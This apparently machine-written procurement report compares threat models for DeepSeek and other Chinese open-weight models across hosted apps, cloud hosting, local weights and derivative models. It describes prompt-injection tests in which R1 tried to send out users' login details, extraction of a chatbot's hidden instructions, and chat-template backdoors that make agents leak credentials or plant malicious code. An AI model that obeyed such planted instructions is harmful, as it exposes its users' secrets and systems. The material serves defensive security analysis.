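# Hosted services, local weights and derivative models: three threat models and the procurement rules that fit them

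## One model name, several ways of using it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have mostly published theirs, and since the summer of 2025 total downloads of Chinese models have exceeded those of American ones. Governments and companies outside China now have to decide which uses of these models to allow.

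A procurement decision can't rest on a model's name alone. A civil servant who types into the DeepSeek app sends text to a company in Hangzhou. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's published weights on a machine with no network connection sends no data to anyone, though the model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to. A product sold under an American brand may contain a Chinese model, or one trained on a Chinese model's answers.

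### Weights, and two ways to make a new model from an old one

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines them as the parameters that determine what a model puts out in response to an input. The weights typically start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software repeats this over a huge amount of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max model on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. When training stops, the developer saves the weights to a file.

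Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns the user's text, the prompt, into tokens, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights. Whoever operates the machine running the model can read the prompt.

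An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, but Luong notes that developers release only the weights for most models described as "open". A closed model is available only through its developer's own website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive answers.

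Anyone who has a model's weights can train them further, which is called fine-tuning. It uses the same procedure as the original training, but starts from the existing weights instead of random numbers and uses a much smaller body of new text chosen for some purpose. The starting model is called the base model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to caption videos, and in late 2025 the resulting model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Developers can also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model by storing its weights less precisely.

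In distillation, a developer puts many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. When the developer works only from the teacher's text, none of the teacher's weights enter the student's file. The student usually starts with weights from another model, so it can descend from both that model and the teacher. A derivative model, in the broad sense, is any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation, and its lineage is the record of all the models it descends from.

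### What a threat model is

In security engineering, a threat model is a statement of the asset to be protected, the adversary, the access that adversary has, and how the adversary could use that access to do harm.

When the civil servant uses the app, the asset is the content of the conversation. The adversary is a foreign government that can legally demand data from companies on its territory. The conversation goes from the phone to the company's servers, and the government can get the records from there. If the same weights run on an isolated machine, the conversation never reaches those servers, so this threat model no longer applies.

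Another threat remains after moving from a hosted service to local weights. The asset is the soundness of the answers, and the adversary is the developer or someone with power over the developer. The access was the training run, which ended before the weights were released, and the path is any behaviour that training fixed in them. Describing this threat does not show that anyone intends harm, but it helps identify which precautions could help. Blocking network traffic will not correct a slanted answer, and testing answers will not recover a prompt already sent outside the organisation.

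### DeepSeek in four forms

DeepSeek is a good example because it has put its name on all of these. It runs a chatbot app and sells access to its models through an API. Both send the user's text to DeepSeek, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the text may physically travel to China.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek also released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, modification or resale. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, but a cloud company or a well-equipped buyer can run it without DeepSeek's involvement.

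The fourth form is a set of smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning. Someone who reports running "DeepSeek" on a laptop is almost certainly running one of these distilled models. The forms are easy to confuse. Luong, for example, lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the distilled models. A rule that depended on R1's ancestry would misclassify R1 if its drafters relied on that entry.

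Many arrangements fall between the company's own service and an isolated machine. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, where customers use a third-party host rather than DeepSeek's service or their own machines. Chinese local governments have installed DeepSeek on premises, but state media reported that those installations maintained a feedback loop with DeepSeek's model team, so a local copy is not always cut off from its developer.

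### Five cases

Five cases cover most of what a buyer is likely to meet.

Case A is a foreign company's chatbot app on an official's phone. The company receives every prompt and can replace the model or change its instructions at any time.

Case B is the same model's weights served by a US cloud provider. The developer published the weights but has no part in running them. The cloud provider receives the prompts and decides which version to serve. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that a trusted cloud significantly reduces the risk to data, but that similar concerns remain for customers of a Chinese cloud, so the benefit depends largely on whether the provider can be trusted.

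In Case C, the buyer runs those weights on its own isolated server, so outsiders receive no data and cannot alter the system. The remaining risks come from the original training and the software that loads the weights.

Case D is a US-branded coding agent that its vendor built by further training a Chinese base model. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running commands, so a bad output can do damage before anyone reads it. The buyer may not know about the base model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China wrote in a November 2026 report that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

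Case E starts with the weights of Llama, an American model, and is trained further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. DeepSeek has released models of this kind, but anyone with access to R1 can generate the outputs and train one.

| Case | Who receives the prompts | Who can change the model | Whose training shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foreign chatbot app | The foreign company | The foreign company, at any time | The foreign company |
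| B. Same weights, US cloud | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The foreign company |
| C. Same weights, isolated server | Nobody outside the buyer | The buyer | The foreign company |
| D. US coding agent on a Chinese base | The US vendor and any host it uses | The US vendor | The Chinese developer, then the US vendor |
| E. Llama trained on R1 outputs | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Meta, then whoever trained it on R1's answers |

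Hosting affects the first two columns but not the third. From A to C, the buyer gains control of the data and of updates, while the training stays the same. In D and E the ancestry changes too, but the buyer can't infer the hosting from that. The vendor in case D could run its agent in Virginia or rent capacity in Singapore.

### How widely people use these models

The best-known download figures come from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily story reposted by a Chinese trade-promotion body, the report put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family from Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion for the year to that point, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads. CCPIT presents that as a cumulative total across all platforms, but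 Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, places it within the previous six months. Because the period is unclear, the figure is best left out of comparisons.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives an older but more careful count. It tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and excludes other kinds, such as image generators. By March 2026, the Chinese models on its list had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and the American models 723 million. A year earlier, the American models had led by 177 million to 97 million.

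Derivatives matter more for cases D and E, and their shift has been larger. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly consistent with that daily rate. Alibaba's own figure is again higher, at over 300,000.

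*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), reports from the same summer study that most US open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. These adaptations include compressed copies and versions reformatted for particular chips, many of them uploaded by the chipmaker AMD. Such copies involve little or no new training. The finding is therefore good evidence that Chinese weights circulate under American accounts, but weaker evidence that American firms are building new products on them.

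Price and licensing explain much of the demand. According to the autumn report, leading open models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses. Of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights in the summer study, 81% had one of two very permissive licences, and none barred commercial use.

Two measures do not rely on downloads. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many different models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. The six Chinese models among its top nine accounted for 111.16 trillion of them and the three American ones for 19.21 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In academic research, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers that used a single family of models and found that Chinese families made up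 60.5% of the open-weight use. These sources all agree, and there is no serious doubt that Chinese models lead among open ones. It is much less certain how many organisations depend on them, and for what.

### What the counts miss

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time. Lambert and Brand warn that such traffic especially inflates the numbers for small models. The effect could be large. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to 腾讯科技. Most of the billions of downloads are therefore not of the large models that lawmakers tend to have in mind.

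Download counts can also understate use. A cloud provider can download a model once, keep a copy and serve it to thousands of customers, and a bank can do the same for its whole staff. Payments to developers don't reveal much about use either. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the US companies that congressional investigators found using Chinese models, said they had paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

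The gaps affect the five cases unevenly. Using the app in case A involves no download of weights, and OpenRouter's figures do not include it either, because they exclude consumer apps and developers' own APIs. They also exclude cloud platforms and on-premises machines, so they omit cases B and C. Case C might be recorded as one download, after which the server goes offline permanently.

Cases D and E are even harder to count. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that records a model's parent. If a company fine-tunes Qwen privately and sells the result as a service, it uploads no model to tag, so their count misses it. A Llama model trained on R1's answers has Llama as its parent, and if its maker tags it that way, Lambert and Brand count it under the United States.

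## Hosted services: where the data goes and who controls the answers

In case A, a civil servant opens the DeepSeek app, attaches a draft contract and asks for a summary. The app sends the contract to DeepSeek's servers, where the company can read it, keep it and decide what answer comes back.

### The path of one prompt

The app starts sending data before the user has typed anything. NowSecure (2025), a mobile security firm, ran the iPhone version on real devices shortly after it reached the top of the App Store. On first launch the app fetched its settings, registered the phone and built a profile of it. It also sent performance data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform, and exchanged data with Intercom, which supplies customer-service software.

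The app sends each prompt to DeepSeek's own chat servers over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects the text from anyone listening on the network, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. DeepSeek then keeps the exchange, which is how the app can show old chats.

Under its privacy policy of February 2026, DeepSeek collects account details, user input, messages to its support staff, device and network data, logs, location and cookies (DeepSeek, 2026). According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that the service also processes uploaded files. The policy names a company in Hangzhou as the controller, the party legally responsible for the data, and states that DeepSeek collects, processes and stores the data in China. Outside suppliers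 and other companies in DeepSeek's group can also process it.

Under its policy, DeepSeek keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, and may keep data longer for legal reasons or to improve its services. Users can delete their chat history, but the policy sets no deadline for erasing the copies on DeepSeek's servers.

DeepSeek probably does not record how people type, although the claim that it does is widely repeated. American critics cited an early version of the policy that listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms". DeepSeek later told South Korea's regulator that it had written the clause before settling the app's design and had never collected such data anywhere. It has since removed the clause, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported. The denial is the company's own account, but the evidence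 the critics cited also came from the company.

### What the operator does with the data

The operator of a hosted service already has the text users send, so it can misuse that text without breaking into anything. The best evidence of what DeepSeek did with prompts comes from South Korea, where the service launched on 15 January 2025. That April, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission published its finding that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users or mentioning it in its policy (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate Volcano, also received users' prompts.

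DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The commission replied that neither purpose required the prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete those it had already sent.

The commission estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users. The app had about 50,000 users a day for a month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million, so the estimate seems to count someone who used the app every day about 30 times. The number of different people was probably much lower.

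The inquiry found that prompts went to a company users had not been told about. The commission did not report that Volcano had misused them or given them to the Chinese state. Its head of investigations, Nam Seok, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek was at fault for not informing users or getting their permission. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

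DeepSeek also trained on Korean users' prompts, as many AI companies do, but offered no way to refuse until 17 March 2025. Its policy now gives European users a right to opt out, although Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, doubts that regulators can check whether the company honours it. The February 2025 version of the policy (DeepSeek, 2025) mentioned research and development in describing what DeepSeek's group companies do with personal data, and the 2026 version adds training foundation models.

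### What the Chinese state can demand

The main legal power comes from the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 16 allows their officers, with the right papers, to question people and examine or obtain files. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution.

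The law requires agencies to respect human rights, forbids them to exceed their powers or leak personal information, and lets people report abuses. But none of its articles on cooperation requires a court to approve a demand. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing can therefore get user data without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. An analysis on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, found signs that the drafters wanted to move from "defense" to "offense" by making people and companies actively help gather intelligence.

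DeepSeek's policy allows it to share data with public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Most online services reserve a similar right, so the clause matters mainly because of China's National Intelligence Law. The law and the policy show that the state can demand data and that DeepSeek holds data in China, but not that any agency has asked for it. The lack of a known request is only weak reassurance, because Article 7 of the law also obliges people to keep intelligence work secret.

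Some critics allege a direct connection to the Chinese state. Feroot Security, a web security company, found code in DeepSeek's web version that could send user data to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) summarises this finding and a later check for the Associated Press, in which other experts confirmed a link to China Mobile in the login system. One of those experts saw no data move during testing, but thought the code was probably active for some users. In April 2025 the House select committee on China called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". In the same report, the committee acknowledged that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed", according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The evidence supports the existence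 of the code, but not the committee's claim that DeepSeek is a direct intelligence channel.

### A breach and an insecure app

A breach exposes data to people neither the user nor the operator authorised. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses and, within minutes, found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries from 6 January onwards, including chat messages in plain text and API keys, the secret codes that software uses to prove which account it belongs to. An outsider could have taken full control of the database.

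DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour of hearing from Wiz, according to the Center for Internet Security. Wiz had deliberately done no more than list the database's contents, and its report does not establish whether anyone else had accessed it earlier. One chat can produce many log entries, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations. The finding does show that DeepSeek's logs contained readable chats, which the encryption between phone and server could not protect.

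DeepSeek's iPhone app also exposed user data. Apple's phones normally block apps from sending data unencrypted, but NowSecure found that DeepSeek had turned this protection off throughout the app. The app then sent registration and device data unencrypted, so anyone on the same network path could read or alter it. It also encrypted some data with 3DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app, where an attacker could extract it. NowSecure recovered a username and password from a cache on the phone, although an attacker would generally have needed physical access to the unlocked phone.

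NowSecure included prompts among the data at risk, but its own list of the app's connections shows that chat traffic was encrypted. The study is therefore good evidence that device data leaked in transit, but not that prompts did. In *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), IT staff at the University of Waterloo in Canada said they had confirmed the missing encryption. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that by late April DeepSeek had fixed several of the weaknesses that foreign media had criticised, so the February findings don't describe the current app. Using the website instead would avoid flaws in the iPhone app, but the prompt would still reach the same servers.

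NowSecure also found that one of the Volcengine addresses led to a server that appeared to be in the United States, on a network registered to an American telecoms company. A firewall that blocked only Chinese addresses would have let that traffic through.

### Control over the answers

A hosted service also lets the operator control what the user reads, because the model's output passes through the operator's software, which can change it. When WIRED asked DeepSeek's app about the treatment of journalists, the app displayed most of an answer, then erased it and suggested talking about maths, coding and logic instead. A language model can only add to its text, so a separate filter must have removed the answer. Running the weights elsewhere avoids that filter, but not any censorship that training put into the weights.

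The operator can also place hidden instructions ahead of the user's text. Researchers at the security firm Wallarm got DeepSeek's chatbot to reveal some of its instructions. An operator could add a single line telling the model to avoid a subject or recommend a product, without retraining it.

Updates can be just as hard to notice. A customer asks for a model by name, but the operator decides which weights that name refers to, and could switch to a newer version or to a compressed one that costs less to run. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, the same question can get different answers even when nothing has changed, so one odd reply proves little. A buyer who asks the same set of questions every week would catch a large change, but could easily miss one on a subject outside the set.

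The operator can also see which account, device and network a prompt comes from, so it could treat users differently, including by giving them different answers. DeepSeek's app connects to an address for looking up the user's country. NowSecure gives the example of two people asking the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other has a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would be a more interesting target for espionage. So a government that tests the service from an ordinary account can't be sure its officials will get the same answers.

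Silent updates and tailored answers are possible on any hosted service, including American ones. The Korean, Wiz and NowSecure investigations of DeepSeek examined data handling and security, but did not test for silent updates or tailored answers.

Finally, the service can stop. DeepSeek's web chat and API both went down on 16 December 2025, and its incident report shows 36 minutes between the first and last notices (DeepSeek, 2025). In January of that year, the company briefly stopped accepting new users after what it described as a large-scale attack. Regulators can also interrupt access. DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores for ten weeks at the commission's request, although people who already had it could keep using it (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned the company from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force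 a year later. An office that relies on a hosted model for its daily work needs a replacement ready for all of these situations.

### Connecting the model to files and tools

A hosted model receives a file from the user's computer only when software on the user's side reads the file and copies the text into a prompt. With an agent, this happens repeatedly. The model requests a list of a folder's contents, the software sends it, and the model then requests one of the files. Each new prompt usually includes the earlier material again. A ten-word request to fix a bug can therefore send thousands of lines of source code to the operator, along with any passwords that programmers left in them.

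DeepSeek asks users in its policy not to provide sensitive personal data. A careful user can follow that advice when typing into a chat window, but has much less control after connecting the service to a mailbox, because the agent may open messages the user has forgotten about.

Tools also extend the operator's control from answers to actions, because an agent may run a harmful command with all the permissions the user has given it. The operator, or an intruder who had taken over its servers, could cause this deliberately.

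An outsider can also try to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. Christakis reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested this in simulated environments. The most robust DeepSeek model tested, a version of R1, followed such instructions and tried to send out the user's login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for two leading American models. The center ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the weakness is in the model and would remain if a buyer changed hosts. Buyers can limit the damage by giving an agent access to one folder instead of a whole drive, and by requiring a person to approve commands and outgoing messages.

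### American services seen from Europe

A European official could object that replacing DeepSeek with ChatGPT only changes which foreign government can demand the data, and would be partly right. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. Congress wrote Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to let intelligence agencies target non-Americans outside the United States and compel communications companies to help. A special court reviews the general rules for choosing targets but does not approve each target. Congress has passed Section 702 only for limited periods, so buyers need to check what is currently in force.

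In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to American companies, because US law did not limit surveillance enough or give Europeans an effective remedy. The US government then tightened its surveillance rules and created a body to hear complaints, and in 2023 the European Commission approved a new arrangement.

The EU has no such arrangement with China. Berlin's commissioner said in June 2025 that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access, and that DeepSeek's users lack enforceable rights against them. American companies can challenge orders in independent courts, and some have done so publicly. These differences justify treating the two countries differently on legal safeguards, but a European defence ministry that wants no foreign government to be able to demand its documents would have to exclude American services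 too.

Where data is stored matters as well as the company's nationality. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws give Beijing broader grounds to access data that American firms hold in China, and that these laws may compel the firms' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work.

Berlin accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring personal data to China, but Christakis argues that this was probably the wrong charge. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection board, a foreign company that collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek mostly does, is not making a "transfer". The company still has to protect the data, inform users and have a legal basis for using it. A procurement clause that only forbids a supplier to "transfer" data abroad could likewise fail to cover case A, where the official's own phone sends the data to China.

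### When another company hosts the weights

In case B, the prompt goes to a US cloud provider instead of DeepSeek. NowSecure recommended this as an alternative to the app and named Microsoft as one provider. The change affects each kind of exposure differently.

| Exposure | DeepSeek's own service (case A) | The same weights at a US cloud (case B) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own use | DeepSeek, its group and its suppliers hold the data | The provider holds it, under its contract with the buyer |
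| State compulsion | Chinese law applies | US law applies, plus local law wherever the provider keeps data |
| Breach | Depends on DeepSeek's security | Depends on the provider's security |
| Insecure app | DeepSeek's app or website | The provider's or the buyer's own software |
| Filters and hidden instructions | DeepSeek sets them | The provider and the buyer set them |
| Updates | DeepSeek can change the model at any time | The provider chooses the version, and a contract can fix it |
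| Loss of service | DeepSeek can withdraw it | The provider can drop the model, but the buyer can take the weights to another host |

Most of these risks move to the provider rather than disappearing. A cloud company can also suffer a breach or keep prompts longer than the buyer expects. Its advantage is that the buyer can choose it for its security record and enforce a contract against it in a court both sides accept.

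All of this depends on the provider running the weights itself. An American app that offers "DeepSeek" may instead pass each prompt to DeepSeek's API, so the data still goes to China. DeepSeek's policy does not cover users of other developers' apps, and leaves those developers to explain what happens to the data. Inspecting the app's network traffic can't rule out forwarding to DeepSeek, because the phone may connect only to the American company's servers, which then forward the prompt.

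A buyer has to ask the provider who runs the model and in which country, which subcontractors can see prompts, how long they keep those prompts and whether anyone trains on them. The contract should also name the exact version of the weights and require notice before the provider changes it. If the provider drops that version, a buyer that has kept a copy of the weights can have another company run them.

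## Running the weights yourself: what stops and what software risk remains

In case C, the buyer runs the weights on its own server and takes over the cloud provider's job of choosing, configuring and patching the software. Most of the remaining security risk lies in that software.

### Why weights cannot send data

Inference combines the numbers in the weights file with the numbers that represent the prompt, using multiplication, addition and a few other mathematical functions. None of these operations can open a network connection, which requires a program to make a request to the operating system. Training affects which tokens the calculation produces, but it can't add a new kind of operation.

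An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, states as a general rule that open models on the user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere". That is true of the weights, but an installation also includes software that can connect to the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can also send prompts to models in the cloud, so a user who selects "deepseek-v4-pro:cloud" in Ollama is using a hosted service.

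The Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) exempts DeepSeek's open models only if they run locally and can't communicate with the company's servers. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University, adds that even a local model can send web requests unless someone controls its outside communication. The advice to control that communication is sound, although the surrounding software sends the requests, rather than the model itself.

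### The model file and the code that loads it

Many models still come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include any command, and loading the file runs them. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on a developer's machine when loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found pickle models in circulation that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control.

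The safetensors format holds only a model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading it runs no code from the file. But *PickleBall* (2025), which examined popular repositories on Hugging Face, found that pickle models were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising. Maintainers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a buyer has to check which file the software opens.

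Some models also need their own Python code. If a developer invents a new architecture, the standard software may not be able to run it, so the developer publishes code that can. In Transformers, the most widely used library for loading models, this code runs only if the user switches on an option to trust it, and then it has all of the user's permissions. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Their example is DeepSeek-R1, though they don't suggest that its code is malicious.

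An automated checker flagged something in 7.7% of those repositories. Most of the findings were trivial, but 4,415 concerned code that downloads further material without checking its integrity, so a buyer could review the code and still run something different later. These are signs of careless programming rather than attacks. The scanners Hugging Face uses concentrate on the model files, so a buyer can learn little about the accompanying code from a clean result.

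### Prompt templates

A chat model processes a conversation as a single text, with markers that show who wrote each message. A small program called a chat template builds this text every time the model runs. In GGUF, a common file format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Volunteers make many GGUF files from the weights that developers release, so the last person to edit the template may have no connection with the developer.

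In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested what a dishonest volunteer could do. They left the weights of eighteen models alone but altered their templates so that a particular phrase in the user's message would add a hidden instruction to the prompt. When the phrase appeared, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, they performed as well as before. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's scans missed it. The researchers built these attacks themselves, but the results show that a copy of a DeepSeek model can behave differently from the original even when its weights are identical.

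An attacker can also use a template to attack the server directly. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in April 2026 that SGLang, a widely used inference server, would run Python code hidden in a model's template because it did not confine templates to a restricted environment. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so that release seems to have fixed the flaw. Such a fix would not stop the attack by Fogel and colleagues, because their templates use only ordinary features of the template language.

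### The inference server and its updates

The inference server accepts prompts, runs the model and returns the answers. Its flaws are mostly ones that security teams already know how to deal with. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories about language-model software and found that the most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of data, with none specific to language models.

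In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. An attacker could send the server a malformed model file and obtain parts of its memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. GGUF files contain no pickled Python objects, but the program that reads them can still have bugs. A server that loads safetensors weights can also still use pickle elsewhere. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described an optional part of SGLang that accepted pickle data over the network, with no patch available at the time.

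A flaw in vLLM, another inference server, comes close to an exception to the rule that weights can't do anything alone. In August 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed that its component for reading Qwen3-Coder's tool requests could run part of a model's output as Python code. This could happen only with tool calling switched on and that component in use, according to the advisory reproduced by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident centre. A user also had to get the model to produce the code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025). The model still only wrote text, but the server executed part of it before any tool had run.

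Updates repair such flaws and can introduce new ones. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's incident response team, published a flaw in Ollama for Windows reported by Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security firm Striga. The software installed updates silently without checking the digital signature that would show who made them, so anyone able to tamper with the update traffic could have installed their own program. CERT Polska confirmed the flaw in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5, so a Windows user who moved to 0.17.1 to stop the memory leak still had the faulty updater.

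Leaving old software in place is no safer, and it is common. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Ollama servers open to the internet and looked at five known flaws. Of the addresses running a vulnerable version, between 0.43% and 2.90% later upgraded, depending on the flaw. The true share is probably higher, because the study would not count a server that changed its address and then upgraded.

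### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama has no built-in password system. The normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the official Docker image, a ready-made package for servers, accepts them from anywhere by default. Many tutorials also tell users to change the normal installation to do the same so that colleagues can connect. Without a firewall, anyone who finds the server can use its models, delete them or add new ones.

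Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059. Over the year they saw 152,137 addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on a single day and 10.3% on at least 90 days. Machines change addresses, so the number of servers was lower. The Hacker News reported that the memory leak affected over 300,000 servers, which is hard to reconcile with these daily counts unless it includes many servers that outsiders can't reach.

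Elzer and colleagues set up four fake servers to find out what happens to an open one. These decoys, called honeypots, have no legitimate users, so every request is at least suspicious. Two ran at a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one gave fixed replies, while the other remembered earlier requests and could answer simple prompts. None ran a real model. The experiment recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Even the least busy server received about 240 requests a day.

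| What the request tried to do | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List the models or identify the software | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Get a model to process text | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the prompts were trivial, such as simple sums, and were probably checks for a working model. Some visitors were legitimate research scanners, but others tried to read cloud passwords and login keys, install cryptocurrency miners, or plant a model that asked its users for bitcoin. A few offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping to use it as an agent on the victim's machine.

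The study is good evidence that strangers will find an open server and that some of them will attack it. It can't show how often they would succeed, because the decoys had nothing to steal, and a handful of very active addresses produced much of the traffic. The danger doesn't depend on the model's country of origin, so an open server running Llama is just as exposed as one running Qwen. A buyer who moved from DeepSeek's app to its own badly configured server could end up with less privacy.

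### When the output becomes an action

Everything so far assumes that the model's answer is only text for someone to read. An agent's software also carries out the tool requests in that answer. If that software can run commands and the machine is online, the model can write a command that uploads a file to an outside server, even though the weights themselves only do arithmetic.

Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with two existing agent systems, BrowserUse and OpenHands. Their altered templates made the agents send out login details and put malicious code into software. In a larger test of 3,868 runs, the attack got past every defence against hidden instructions that the benchmarks provided. Those defences examine text from users and tools, whereas the template adds its instruction elsewhere in the prompt. A backdoor in the weights could act through tools in the same way.

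Even if the model is isolated, a person can also copy code it wrote to a connected machine and run it there. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's remark that weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators, but adds that nobody can rule out backdoors in the code a model generates.

### Case C with and without tools

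Suppose a hospital runs R1 on a server with no outside connection and uses it to summarise referral letters. A clerk pastes in a letter and checks the summary against the original. The letter may stay in the server's logs, where an intruder or a curious colleague inside the hospital could find it, but DeepSeek can't get it. Malicious loading code could damage the server but couldn't send the letter out. The summary could still be wrong or slanted.

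The hospital's IT department then uses the same weights in an agent that maintains the appointment system. The agent has a shell, so it can run any command its user account allows. It has internet access to look up documentation, and it can read a settings file that contains the password to the patient database. One of the web pages it opens contains a hidden instruction to send that file to an outside address. The model produces the command, as R1 sometimes did in the US government's tests, and the agent program runs it, which gives the attacker the database password.

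Nobody had to tamper with the weights for this to happen, and DeepSeek was not involved. A backdoor could have leaked the same file, and so could a mistake, such as the agent posting its settings to a public forum while asking for help. The same restrictions on the agent limit all of these risks, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is most likely.

### Controls that match the risks

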